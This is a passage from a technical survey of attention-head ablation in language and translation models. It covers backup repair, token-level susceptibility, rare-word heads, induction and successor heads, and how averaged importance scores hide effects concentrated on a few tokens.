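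D is what the removed heads had contributed directly to the margin, and H is how far the margin fell. The other three terms measure repair. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the combined change in all the remaining heads and neuron layers, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. Any of these three can be negative, in which case it lowers the margin further.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the remaining heads and neuron layers for 0.51, and rescaling for 0.14. Rescaling probably plays a smaller role here than in Rushing and Nanda's results because the margin is a difference between two logits, and enlarging both changes it less.

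To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues removed heads from each model until the lost contribution was about 0.8 logits, weakening the last head where necessary. They then tested each Pythia model on 2,000 new prompts. In another run, they blocked the repair by holding the suppression heads and the most helpful backup heads at their original outputs.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed, D (logits) | Fall in margin, H (logits) | H as a share of D | Fall in margin with repair blocked (logits) |
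|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the margin was slightly higher after the removal than before it. In the three larger ones, more than half of the lost contribution reached the output. The change comes fairly abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B. (In the 1.4B model, blocking the repair also reduced D to 0.71, so its last figure is not strictly comparable.)

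One reason is that the larger models had less copy suppression to reduce. The suppression heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and by only 0.2 in the 12B model. The remaining heads also restored less overall in the larger models. But some repair still mattered at 12B, where blocking only the backup heads increased the fall in the margin from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they damaged the retrieval heads by quantizing them, which means storing their weights at lower precision. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in Pythia-410M to 91 per cent in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41 per cent in the smallest model they tested to 98 per cent in the largest. When they instead removed a random half of the heads they were willing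 to prune, repair was close to zero on average and did not vary consistently with model size.

If large models also show less repair on ordinary text, removing a single head from one could do more damage on the tokens that head affects most than results from small models suggest. Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They damaged groups of heads on templated sentences and reported averages over prompts, which do not show how the damage varied between prompts.

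### Token-level values without ablation

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a way to connect heads to individual tokens without removing any heads. They make many small random changes to one head's weights, choosing changes that keep the overall loss fairly low. For each changed version w, they record the average loss on ordinary text, L(w), and the loss on a particular token, ℓ_t(w). The per-token susceptibility measures how the two vary together:

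χ_h(t) = −Cov[L(w), ℓ_t(w)] + c_h

Baker and colleagues subtract the head's average susceptibility to remove the constant c_h, which is the same for every token. A negative value then suggests that the head supports the prediction of token t, because changes that worsen the model overall tend to worsen that prediction too. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction.

They calculated these values for all 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, using about 163,000 tokens from each of several text sources. The results contain patterns that an average would hide. For one head, the values for the token "to" in scientific papers formed two clusters, positive when "to" was an ordinary English word and negative when it was part of a typesetting command.

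Susceptibility cannot replace the token-level effect d_h(t), however. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibility with the change in loss after zero ablation for two heads on program code and mathematics problems, and found a negligible correlation. Susceptibility describes the response to small changes in a head's weights, while ablation removes the head's output completely.

A single pattern, roughly equal across all the heads in a layer, also explained 95 per cent of the variance in susceptibility in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second-largest pattern explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in either layer, but it distinguished induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from most of the others. Small differences like these matter more than the shared pattern for choosing which head to delete.

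The method also costs more as models grow, because it needs a separate set of random changes for each head. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to calculate susceptibilities for every head in Pythia-410M at one stage of training, and $5,000 to do the same for Pythia-1.4B.

### How few heads have published distributions

L10H7 appears to be the only head with a published tail share for its effect on loss in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues also provide an interactive page that shows how removing it changes the loss on individual tokens. For other heads in GPT-2 small, they reported how often the direct effect was harmful, but not tail shares. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens for four of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M, but their plots show logits instead of loss. Baker and colleagues published full distributions for all 16 heads of their model, but these show susceptibilities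 rather than effects on loss.

L10H7 may also be unusual. McDougall and colleagues chose it because it suppresses predictions, which is not the main role of most heads, and they found no other head in larger models that fitted their description as cleanly. The tail share could be much smaller for a head that contributes to nearly every prediction, and much larger for one that recognizes a rare kind of text.

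Anyone who already computes mean ablation scores for the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small could also measure those heads' tail shares just by saving the loss on each token before averaging.

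## Heads that attend to rare words in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) report in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that every translation model they examined had a head that attends mainly to rare words. These heads had high averaged importance scores, so averaging did not hide them. Their effect seems likely to be concentrated on a few tokens, but the study did not measure which words the models translated worse without them.

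The models translated English into Russian, German or French, and each was trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs, mainly from news. Another English-to-Russian model was trained on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles. The encoder had six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. Unlike the heads in GPT-2, encoder heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

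Voita and colleagues scored the heads without removing them. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's decision. The method starts from one output value and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on. Unit i receives this much from unit k:

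R(i←k) = R(k) × a(i)w(i,k) / Σⱼ a(j)w(j,k)

Here R(k) is the relevance that unit k has already received, a(i) is the activation of unit i, and w(i,k) is the weight connecting the two.

If three units contribute 4, 3 and −1 to an output of 6, those numbers are their relevances. If the first unit got three quarters of its value from one input and a quarter from another, those inputs receive relevances of 3 and 1. The total remains 6 at every layer. Bach and colleagues pointed out that many different divisions would preserve the total, and that some would be meaningless.

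Attention makes the division harder because a head multiplies its attention weights by the information it moves, and both depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) explain in *RelP* that this can break the conservation of relevance, and that treating the attention weights as constants restores it. Using newer rules of this kind, they estimated the effect of replacing parts of a model's activity with activity from another prompt. Their estimates were much closer to the measured effects than gradient-based estimates, but the improvement was smaller for attention outputs than for neuron layers. Voita and colleagues used older rules that ignore the network's non-linear activation functions, so this test does not directly validate their scores.

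For each word the model generated, Voita and colleagues traced the relevance of the highest logit back to the encoder heads. They added up the relevance of each head's units, divided it by the total for all the heads in that layer, and averaged the result over every generation step in a development set, a set of sentences kept out of training. A head's score is therefore its average share of the relevance in its layer. If eight heads split the relevance evenly, each would score 12.5 per cent.

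Like the mean ablation effect, this average can hide an occasional large contribution. But in all four models, one head in the first layer scored far above the other seven. Dividing by the layer's total limits how much any one step can add to the average. If no relevance is negative, a head with an average share of 40 per cent must contribute on at least 40 per cent of steps. Negative values can push a share above 100 per cent, so the limit is not strict, but this head is unlikely to resemble the invented head A, which matters on only one token in 1,000.

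A high relevance score does not show that removing the head would raise the loss. The word with the highest logit is the model's top prediction, which may be wrong. The method also leaves the head in place, so it can't measure how much other heads would compensate if it were removed.

### A relevant head with low maximum attention

Voita and colleagues compared relevance with a simpler measure they called confidence. For each token, they took the head's largest attention weight, excluding attention to the end-of-sentence marker, and averaged these weights over the development set. The two measures agreed reasonably well. The one clear exception was the first-layer head with the highest relevance, which had low confidence.

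A head can consistently favor one word without giving it most of its attention. If it gives 30 per cent to the rarest word in a sentence and spreads the rest thinly over 23 others, its confidence is 0.3. A researcher who chose heads by confidence would probably have missed the rare-word head, although it ranked first in its layer by averaged relevance score. This is therefore not a simple case of a mean hiding an important head.

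### How often the head attended to rare words

The head attended mainly to the least frequent tokens in a sentence. Voita and colleagues tested this on sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most common. In the subtitle model, the head pointed to the rarest token in 66 per cent of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83 per cent. In the news models, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than 50 per cent of cases.

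The figure for news is lower partly because the sentences are longer, averaging 24 tokens compared with 8 in the subtitles. Picking a token at random would select one of the two rarest about 25 per cent of the time in a typical subtitle and 8 per cent in a typical news sentence. The subtitle head selected one of them about three times as often as chance, and the news heads at least six times as often. These comparisons are rough because the eligible sentences may have been longer than average.

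"Rare" is also used fairly loosely here. The vocabulary contained about 32,000 tokens, and a sentence was eligible even if its rarest token ranked 501st in frequency. Most news sentences probably contain at least one token outside the top 500, so the head usually has something to attend to. This helps explain why averaging did not hide the head, even though the individual words it attends to are uncommon.

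### Attending to a rare word and helping to translate it

Removing a head may harm the translation of words other than the ones it attends to. Translating the invented sentence "The sommelier opened the port" into French requires choosing between *porto*, the wine, and *port*, the harbor. The rarest word, "sommelier", shows that the wine is meant, so a head that carries information from "sommelier" to the position of "port" would help with the translation of "port". If that head were removed, the position of "sommelier" would still hold its own information, because a head only adds to what is already there. The damage could then fall mostly on "port", the more common word.

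Removing the head could also worsen predictions throughout the translated sentence, because the decoder attends to the encoded source sentence each time it produces a word. Voita and colleagues did not ablate the head and record the loss on each token, so their results do not show which predictions would get worse.

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer followed fixed rules, such as "attend to the previous word". These rules depend only on position, so the seven heads cannot single out rare words. The German-to-English model scored 30.61 BLEU, against 30.99 for an ordinary model. With all eight heads fixed, it scored 30.56. Translation models can therefore get almost the same BLEU score without any encoder head that singles out rare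 words, provided they are trained that way from the start.

Raganato and colleagues also disabled all six learned heads at once in the model with one learned head per layer, which lowered BLEU by 0.78. They then tested whether the model scored a correct translation higher than one with the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. Accuracy fell from 83.4 to 81.6 per cent on one set of sentences and from 77.2 to 75.7 on another. They concluded that the learned heads help to distinguish word senses. They did not report whether any of these heads attended to rare words, and disabling six heads together does not show what one of them does. But the result makes it plausible that a rare-word head would matter for words like "port".

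### Pruning heads with gates

Voita and colleagues next asked how many heads the encoder needed. They gave each head a gate, g_h, that works like Michel and colleagues' mask variable, with 0 removing the head. During training the gates were random, with some probability of being exactly 0, exactly 1 or in between. Training adjusted these probabilities, along with the encoder's weights, to minimize

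translation loss + λ Σ (1 − P(g_h = 0))

The sum is the expected number of heads that remain, and λ sets the penalty for each one, so a higher λ leaves fewer heads. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed. Voita and colleagues started from a trained model and kept the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the functions of the encoder heads they removed.

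The translation loss in this formula is an average. Closing a gate lowers the formula's total if the average loss rises by less than about λ once the remaining encoder weights have adapted. The formula gives no extra weight to preventing severe errors on a few words, so this method could delete head A and keep head B, just as a ranking by mean effect could.

Removing most of the encoder's heads lowered BLEU only slightly. On English-to-Russian news, keeping 10 of the 48 heads left BLEU within 0.15 points of the full model. On subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered it by 0.25 points. Michel and colleagues' larger translation model also produced reasonable translations with 20 per cent of its encoder self-attention heads.

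When Voita and colleagues pruned the subtitle model's encoder to 17 heads, the remaining heads still covered every function they had identified, including attention to rare words. They took this as evidence that these functions were the most important ones. With fewer heads, some functions moved to other heads, so a function can survive pruning even when the head that originally performed it is removed. For example, heads that had attended to neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations.

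Their conclusions emphasize two other kinds of head, positional and syntactic, and their summary of findings lists these two functions but not attention to rare words. Positional heads gave their largest attention weight to the same neighboring position at least 90 per cent of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, at least 10 per cent more accurately than a rule that always chose the most common distance between them.

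None of these BLEU scores measure the effect on rare words separately. Even where pruning a whole model harms rare tokens most, the damage comes from many changes at once and can't be traced to this head.

### Overfitting as an explanation

In a follow-up study, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) raised the possibility that the head was a side effect of training. They measured how strongly each token influenced the others in its sentence. To do this, they prevented the other tokens from attending to it at one layer, then used a statistical measure of similarity to compare those tokens' vectors with the ones from a normal run. A larger difference meant a greater influence.

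Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation models and in every layer of ordinary language models. They were not the most influential tokens in the lower layers of masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. Voita, Sennrich and Titov suspected that hiding or replacing words during training had kept these models from relying too heavily on any single token.

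To test this, they trained new translation and language models, replacing each input token with a random one 10 per cent of the time. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. They linked their finding to the rare-word head and judged the phenomenon "likely due to overfitting", meaning that the models had learned to use rare words in ways that worked only on the training sentences. A rare word can nearly identify a training sentence, so a model could use it to recall the translation.

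This explanation is consistent with the head's high relevance score, since a head can contribute heavily to a model's preferred word without making that word more accurate. But the experiment does not show that the head was useless on new text. The random replacements may also have made rare words a bad guide. In a 24-token sentence, at least one token changes about 92 per cent of the time. Most of the vocabulary is rare, so if the replacements are drawn evenly from it, the rarest token in a training sentence will often be a meaningless replacement. Training would then discourage attention to rare words, even if attending to them had previously helped on new sentences.

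Voita, Sennrich and Titov also measured changes in vectors, not in loss, and they blocked every head in a layer from attending to the token. They did not report whether the rare-word head disappeared from the models trained with random replacements.

### Rare tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) looked for heads that help process rare tokens in two ordinary language models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Liu first identified neurons in the last MLP layer whose removal had an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens, then removed attention heads from earlier layers and measured how much these neurons' activity fell.

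| What Liu removed | Fall in neuron activity, Pythia-410M | Fall in neuron activity, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential single head | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| A random head | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | 42.1% | 45.3% |
| A part of the model outside attention | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The most influential head had barely more effect than a random one, and the difference was much smaller than the reported uncertainty of two to three percentage points. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also very similar (correlation 0.89). Liu concluded that rare tokens do not depend on dedicated heads.

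The heads' effects on these neurons must overlap or partly cancel, so the single-head figures can't be added to get the total effect. Pythia-410M has 16 heads per layer, and 16 falls of 7.1 per cent would add up to 114 per cent, far more than the 42.1 per cent that Liu measured for all the heads together.

Liu, Wang and Li (*Distributed Specialization*, 2025) found a similar pattern in five models with 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In all five, removing a head chosen for its influence had a slightly smaller effect than removing a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced the neurons' activity by 45 to 50 per cent. They tested only the last two layers and left earlier layers to future work.

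These studies make it less likely that a single late head controls the rare-token neurons, but they do not rule out a head that matters much more on a few rare words. Both studies measured neuron activity, not loss. A head might raise the probability of a rare word directly, or through other neurons, without much effect on the neurons Liu chose. The figures are also averages over rare tokens, so a head that mattered only for surnames could still look ordinary.

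Liu's results do not directly contradict those of Voita and colleagues either. The head that Voita and colleagues describe is in the first layer of a translation encoder and attends to rare words in the input. Liu studied neurons in later layers of language models that affect the prediction of rare words in the output.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether language models use different connections for rare and common words. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, much as in Huang's copying task. The researchers ran the task with words of different frequencies and used an automated method to find a small set of connections, called a circuit, that could do it. They did this 75 times across five Pythia models.

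The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained different connections, but connections found for only one frequency range generally helped with the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore found no reliable evidence that these models copy rare and common words differently. Their test could miss differences in accuracy below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they left the rarest words out of the main comparison because only 97 were suitable. They also tested only copying, so a head could still matter mainly on a few rare words in ordinary text.

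### How to test for a rare-word tail

One could test this directly in Voita and colleagues' translation models by identifying the rare-word head on one set of sentences, mean-ablating it on another, and recording the token-level effect, d_h(t), for every word of a human translation. After matching each translated word to its English source, one could compare the effect on translations of the rarest words with the effect on the other words.

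The comparison needs controls because rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase whole words and matched their lengths across frequency ranges. A test of translation should also match words by their original loss, since words the model already predicts poorly may be more sensitive to any change.

The same measurements for the other seven heads in the layer would show whether the effect is specific to this one. Suppose removing the rare-word head increases the translation loss by 0.30 nats on rare words and 0.05 on other words, a gap of 0.25. If removing a typical neighboring head increases it by 0.20 and 0.04, a gap of 0.16, then most of the rare-word head's gap arises because rare words are generally more sensitive to losing a head. Only the remaining 0.09 nats would be specific to the rare-word head.

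The tokens most damaged by removing the head would show whether it has a rare-word tail. In 24-token sentences, translations of the rarest source word make up about 4 per cent of tokens. If they made up half of the most damaged 1 per cent for this head, and a much smaller share for its neighbors, the head would have a rare-word tail. If ambiguous words like "port" dominated instead, the head's effect could still be concentrated, but not on rare words.

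Running the test on both training sentences and new ones would also check the overfitting explanation. An overfitted head should help on the training sentences but do little good, or even harm, on new ones. Repeating the test on models trained with random word replacement would show whether the head and its effects disappear together.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) already uses much of this procedure for other kinds of heads. It mean-ablates selected heads throughout 10,000 documents, measures the loss on each token, and compares a summary of the changes in loss with results for sixteen random sets of heads.

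The translation test would not need an unusually large sample. If the head mattered for only one in 100 of the rarest words, it would affect about one token in 2,400. Measuring its mean effect to within 10 per cent would require about 240,000 independent tokens, or 10,000 news sentences. Voita and colleagues had already set aside 50,000 sentences from the English-French data to study the syntactic heads.

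## Heads needed for repeated text, late positions and number sequences

Some attention heads help only when a text has a particular structure, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered list. For several of these heads, unlike the rare-word head in translation models, researchers have measured how the loss changes when they remove the heads or part of their output. The effect can depend strongly on the token's position and type.

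### How an induction head works

An induction head continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified these heads using sequences of random tokens that repeat in the same order. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the next one only from the earlier copy. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that following token's logit.

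Suppose that a text begins "Marta Ruiz sang first. Then Marta" and the next word is "Ruiz", with each word as one token. Predicting it takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "Ruiz" now holds a record that "Marta" came before it.
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head compares the current token with the records at earlier positions. The record at "Ruiz" matches, so the head attends there.
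3. The induction head raises the logit of "Ruiz".

These steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that the model never saw in training. They can't help with the first "Ruiz", because there is no earlier "Marta" to match. A model with only one layer can't carry them out either, since the induction head needs what the previous-token head has already written. (In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a variant that uses position information to reach the same result.)

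If the text continues "Then Marta bowed", the head has raised the probability of the wrong word and increased the loss. Olsson and colleagues found examples of both outcomes in the opening of *Harry Potter* by comparing a model's predictions before and after induction heads formed in training. The later model was much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. L10H7 corrects this kind of error in GPT-2 small. Other parts of the model also changed between the two stages, so the comparison is not equivalent to removing a head.

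Induction heads follow the simple rule only approximately. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing an induction head's attention with a fixed rule in a two-layer model. The rule allowed attention only to exact matches and to the first token, and it preserved about 65 per cent of the head's effect on the loss. Matching the last two tokens as well preserved another 10 per cent, which left about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

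### Why the benefit grows with position

At the start of a text, an induction head has nothing to match. Suppose that a pair of words appears at random about once every 500 tokens. The chance that it has appeared at least once in the first n tokens is

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

This chance is 10 per cent after 50 tokens, 63 per cent after 500 and 98 per cent after 2,000. It soon levels off for any one pair, but rarer pairs keep becoming available as the text goes on. Words in real text also cluster, so a useful match often appears sooner than random spacing would suggest.

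An induction head's importance score therefore depends on the length of the test texts. Suppose that removing a head adds 0.01 nats per token over the first 512 tokens and 0.03 nats per token after that. Its mean effect is 0.0275 nats on texts of 4,096 tokens, but 0.01 on texts of 512 tokens. The calibration windows in Felicio's study of compressed models were 512 tokens long, so they contained no later positions.

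### Removing one head at a time from small models

Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Some models had only attention layers, and others also had neuron layers. They ran each ablated model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and saved the loss on every token. They repeated this at many stages of training, performing more than 50,000 ablations in total.

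The published results come from a special form of zero ablation that keeps the attention patterns fixed:

1. Run the intact model and record how much attention every head gives to every position.
2. Run the model again with one head's output set to zero, and make all the other heads use the attention they had in the first run.

This makes single removals easier to interpret. In a model with only attention layers, the logits become almost a simple sum of the heads' contributions once the attention is fixed. But the method leaves out any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend. In the "Marta Ruiz" example, removing the previous-token head doesn't stop the induction head from attending to "Ruiz", because the second run reuses the induction head's recorded attention. The previous-token head could therefore look unimportant even though the induction head depends on it. Its score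 under ordinary zero ablation could be quite different.

To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, Olsson and colleagues used an in-context learning score:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss on later tokens minus the loss on earlier ones, averaged over the test texts, is normally negative because later tokens are easier to predict. In models with more than one layer, its size was less than 0.15 nats before induction heads formed and about 0.4 nats afterward.

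Removing induction heads greatly reduced this difference. In the small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The results for small models with neuron layers were similar, but Olsson and colleagues considered them only suggestive, because neurons can combine the outputs of several heads in complicated ways. One six-layer model had an induction head whose removal changed the score in the opposite direction.

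Removing most other heads made the in-context learning score look better. Suppose the loss is 3.4 nats at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, and removing a head raises these to 3.6 and 3.1. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5 nats, although the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens when the model can predict a token either from general knowledge or from the earlier text. Damage to general knowledge would then matter less at token 500, where the model can rely more on earlier text.

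The score can also hide differences between intact models. It was about 0.4 nats for models ranging from a small two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models predicted tokens better at every position. Most of their advantage came within the first ten tokens, so it affected tokens 50 and 500 about equally.

Olsson and colleagues also summarized each removal with a weighted comparison of losses on individual tokens. They took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and measured how much its loss had changed during the period when induction heads formed. They then measured how closely the damage from removing a head matched this pattern. Apart from a scaling factor, the result is

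Σ w(t) d_h(t)

Here w(t) is the change in loss on token t during that period of training, and d_h(t) is the head's effect on that token. This sum gives more weight than an ordinary mean to the tokens whose loss changed most in training. Those tokens were mostly in repeated text, so the sum is much better at detecting induction heads. But a head that matters only on tokens whose loss did not change would score zero, however much damage removing it did. One head in a six-layer model scored much like an induction head without being one, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain what it did.

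Sampling one token from each text also avoids correlations between nearby tokens, but a sample of 10,000 tokens would include only about ten that depend on the hypothetical head A.

### Removing groups of heads from larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads also explain how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. They identified function-vector heads by giving the model prompts with shuffled answers, replacing one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

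Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation to remove groups of heads, from 1 to 20 per cent of the total, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the largest Pythia model they tested, this meant about 10 to 200 heads at a time. They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gave the right answer after ten examples, over 19 tasks. They also measured the token-loss difference, which is Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score with the sign reversed, on 10,000 texts.

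Which heads mattered more depended on the measure. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. But removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference in models with more than 345 million parameters, and the gap shrank as models grew.

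That proviso mattered because many heads show some of both behaviors. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without exempting the strongest function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did after random removals. Some of the accuracy loss that earlier studies attributed to removing induction heads may therefore have come from removing heads that showed both behaviors.

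*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, published in October 2026, shows how this kind of damage varies across a text. At each of three sizes (360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters), the study compared an ordinary model with a looped one, which runs some of its layers more than once, and with models grown by duplicating layers during training. It also removed groups of heads, again from 1 to 20 per cent of the total.

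The clearest results by position come from removing 51 of the 576 heads (9 per cent) in the 3-billion-parameter models. Removing induction heads raised the loss by an amount that kept growing throughout texts of 4,096 tokens. Removing function-vector heads did more harm early in the text, after the first few tokens, and the harm then largely leveled off. Removing induction heads eventually became more harmful in the looped and grown models, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads remained more important even at late positions. Each model came from a single training run, so some of the differences between designs could be due to chance.

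The study used a less noisy version of the in-context learning score, averaging the loss over positions 40 to 60 and subtracting the average over positions 490 to 510. With this sign, removing heads changes the score by

mean damage at positions 40–60 − mean damage at positions 490–510

If removing a group of heads adds 0.2 nats at every position, the score does not change. This helps explain why, in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing induction heads lowered the score more even though removing function-vector heads did more damage at late positions. A curve of the damage at each position shows both facts, while the score measures only how uneven the damage was.

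These group results don't show what any single head does. The total can't be divided evenly among the 51 heads, because some may contribute little and others may replace each other. For example, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown 3-billion-parameter model descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. If one of the ten were missing, the others descended from the same head might make up for much of the loss.

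### Induction heads on ordinary and repeated text

The outputs of induction heads show how rarely they act in ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts what each head would output if it gave each kind of token its usual amount of attention, then measures the angle between this prediction and the head's actual output. A score of 0 means the prediction and the output point in the same direction, and higher scores mean the head is responding to something specific in the text.

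In GPT-2 small, known induction heads scored in the bottom third of all heads on ordinary web text. Adler and colleagues then gave the model text that appeared twice in a row and measured the heads on the second copy. The scores of four induction heads rose the most of all 144 heads, by 0.48 to 0.64.

The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Its strongest induction head ranked 203rd of 208 on ordinary text when Adler and colleagues averaged the score over individual positions. It ranked third when they first averaged its outputs for each vocabulary token and then compared those averages with the prediction. These scores are based on outputs rather than loss, but they show that a head's rank can depend heavily on whether one averages before or after comparing.

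### Successor heads

Induction heads predict tokens that have already appeared, but the next number in a numbered list is often new. Successor heads help predict it by mapping a token to the next one in a familiar sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "2" to "3".

*Successor Heads* tested this from the weights. For each token in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, the study calculated which token in the same sequence would have its score raised most by the head. A head counted as a successor head if that token was the next item more than half the time. The study found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

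To see when such a head helps in ordinary text, the study examined L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens each. It replaced the head's direct contribution with its average and recorded where the loss increased. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. Examples included predicting "15" after "14- and", and "third" in a sentence about moving from the second round to the next.

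The head also helped with tasks that its name does not suggest. It helped produce acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". It sometimes copied earlier words, and sometimes helped predict an item further along in a sequence than the next one. This last behavior fits the head's weights, which favor later items over earlier ones. About 29 per cent of the head's reduction in loss did not fit any of the four categories.

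These shares depend on the kind of effect measured. For the head's total effect, succession accounted for 27 per cent of the reduction in loss, and the share outside the four categories rose to about 46 per cent.

The study did not report what fraction of tokens were succession cases, so its results do not give a tail share. If succession cases were 1 per cent of all tokens, the head's average benefit on them would be about 38 times its average over all tokens, counting only benefits. If they were 10 per cent, it would be about four times the overall average.

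A separate test compared heads on a single type of text, using 64 prompts that required the next label in a numbered or lettered list. Removing L12H0's direct contribution lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's. L12H0 therefore appears to matter consistently for such lists, though they account for only part of its total benefit.

### A position signal that matters most inside numbers

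Adler and colleagues also measured how removing a signal about position changed the loss on different kinds of token. GPT-2 adds position information to every token at the start. In GPT-2 small, five heads in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero) write this information into the residual stream again, in a different form. Three of them do this by attending to the first token with a weight that changes steadily with position.

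The researchers removed only this 20-dimensional position signal from the five heads' outputs. They left the original position information in place.

| Token to be predicted | Average change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Inside a number | +0.028 |
| Beginning of a word | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Continuation of a word | −0.006 |
| All tokens | +0.0117 |

Removing the same 20 dimensions from other heads in layer 1 raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random dimensions raised it by 0.0011, so the result is specific to this signal. But the control figures cover all tokens together, so tokens inside numbers may still be more sensitive to any disturbance.

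The effect inside numbers was 2.4 times the overall average, a fairly modest concentration compared with L10H7, whose most affected 5 per cent of tokens averaged ten times that head's overall mean. Numbers probably also contributed little to the total. If 70 per cent of tokens began words, 15 per cent continued them, 12 per cent were punctuation and 3 per cent were inside numbers, the average would be 0.0114 nats, close to the measured value, and numbers would supply only about 7 per cent of it. Each category's figure is itself an average, so the effect could still be much larger on a few tokens within any category.

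The small improvement on word continuations also lowers the overall mean. For a program that mainly handles tables of numbers, 0.028 nats would be a better guide to the harm from losing this signal than 0.0117.

### Breaking an average into groups

Anyone who has saved the token-level effects can calculate a separate mean for each group of tokens. If group g contains a fraction p_g of the tokens and has a mean effect of D_h,g, the usual importance score is

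D_h = Σ p_g D_h,g

The table shows a hypothetical induction head, with tokens grouped by whether the current token has appeared before and, if so, whether the correct next token followed it then.

| Group | Share of tokens | Mean effect (nats) | Contribution to the score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen before, followed by the same token | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Seen before, followed only by other tokens | 50% | −0.01 | −0.005 |
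| Not seen before | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| All tokens | 100% | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The head's score is 0.025 nats, but its mean effect is 12 times larger where the text repeats. The grouping also separates the head's helpful effects from its harmful ones, which partly cancel in the overall score.

Tokens can be grouped by position into bins that double in width (positions 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on), as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* did when comparing intact models. This gives more detail at the start of the text, where the loss changes fastest. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the last bin contains half the tokens, so each bin needs to be weighted by p_g when the bins are combined.

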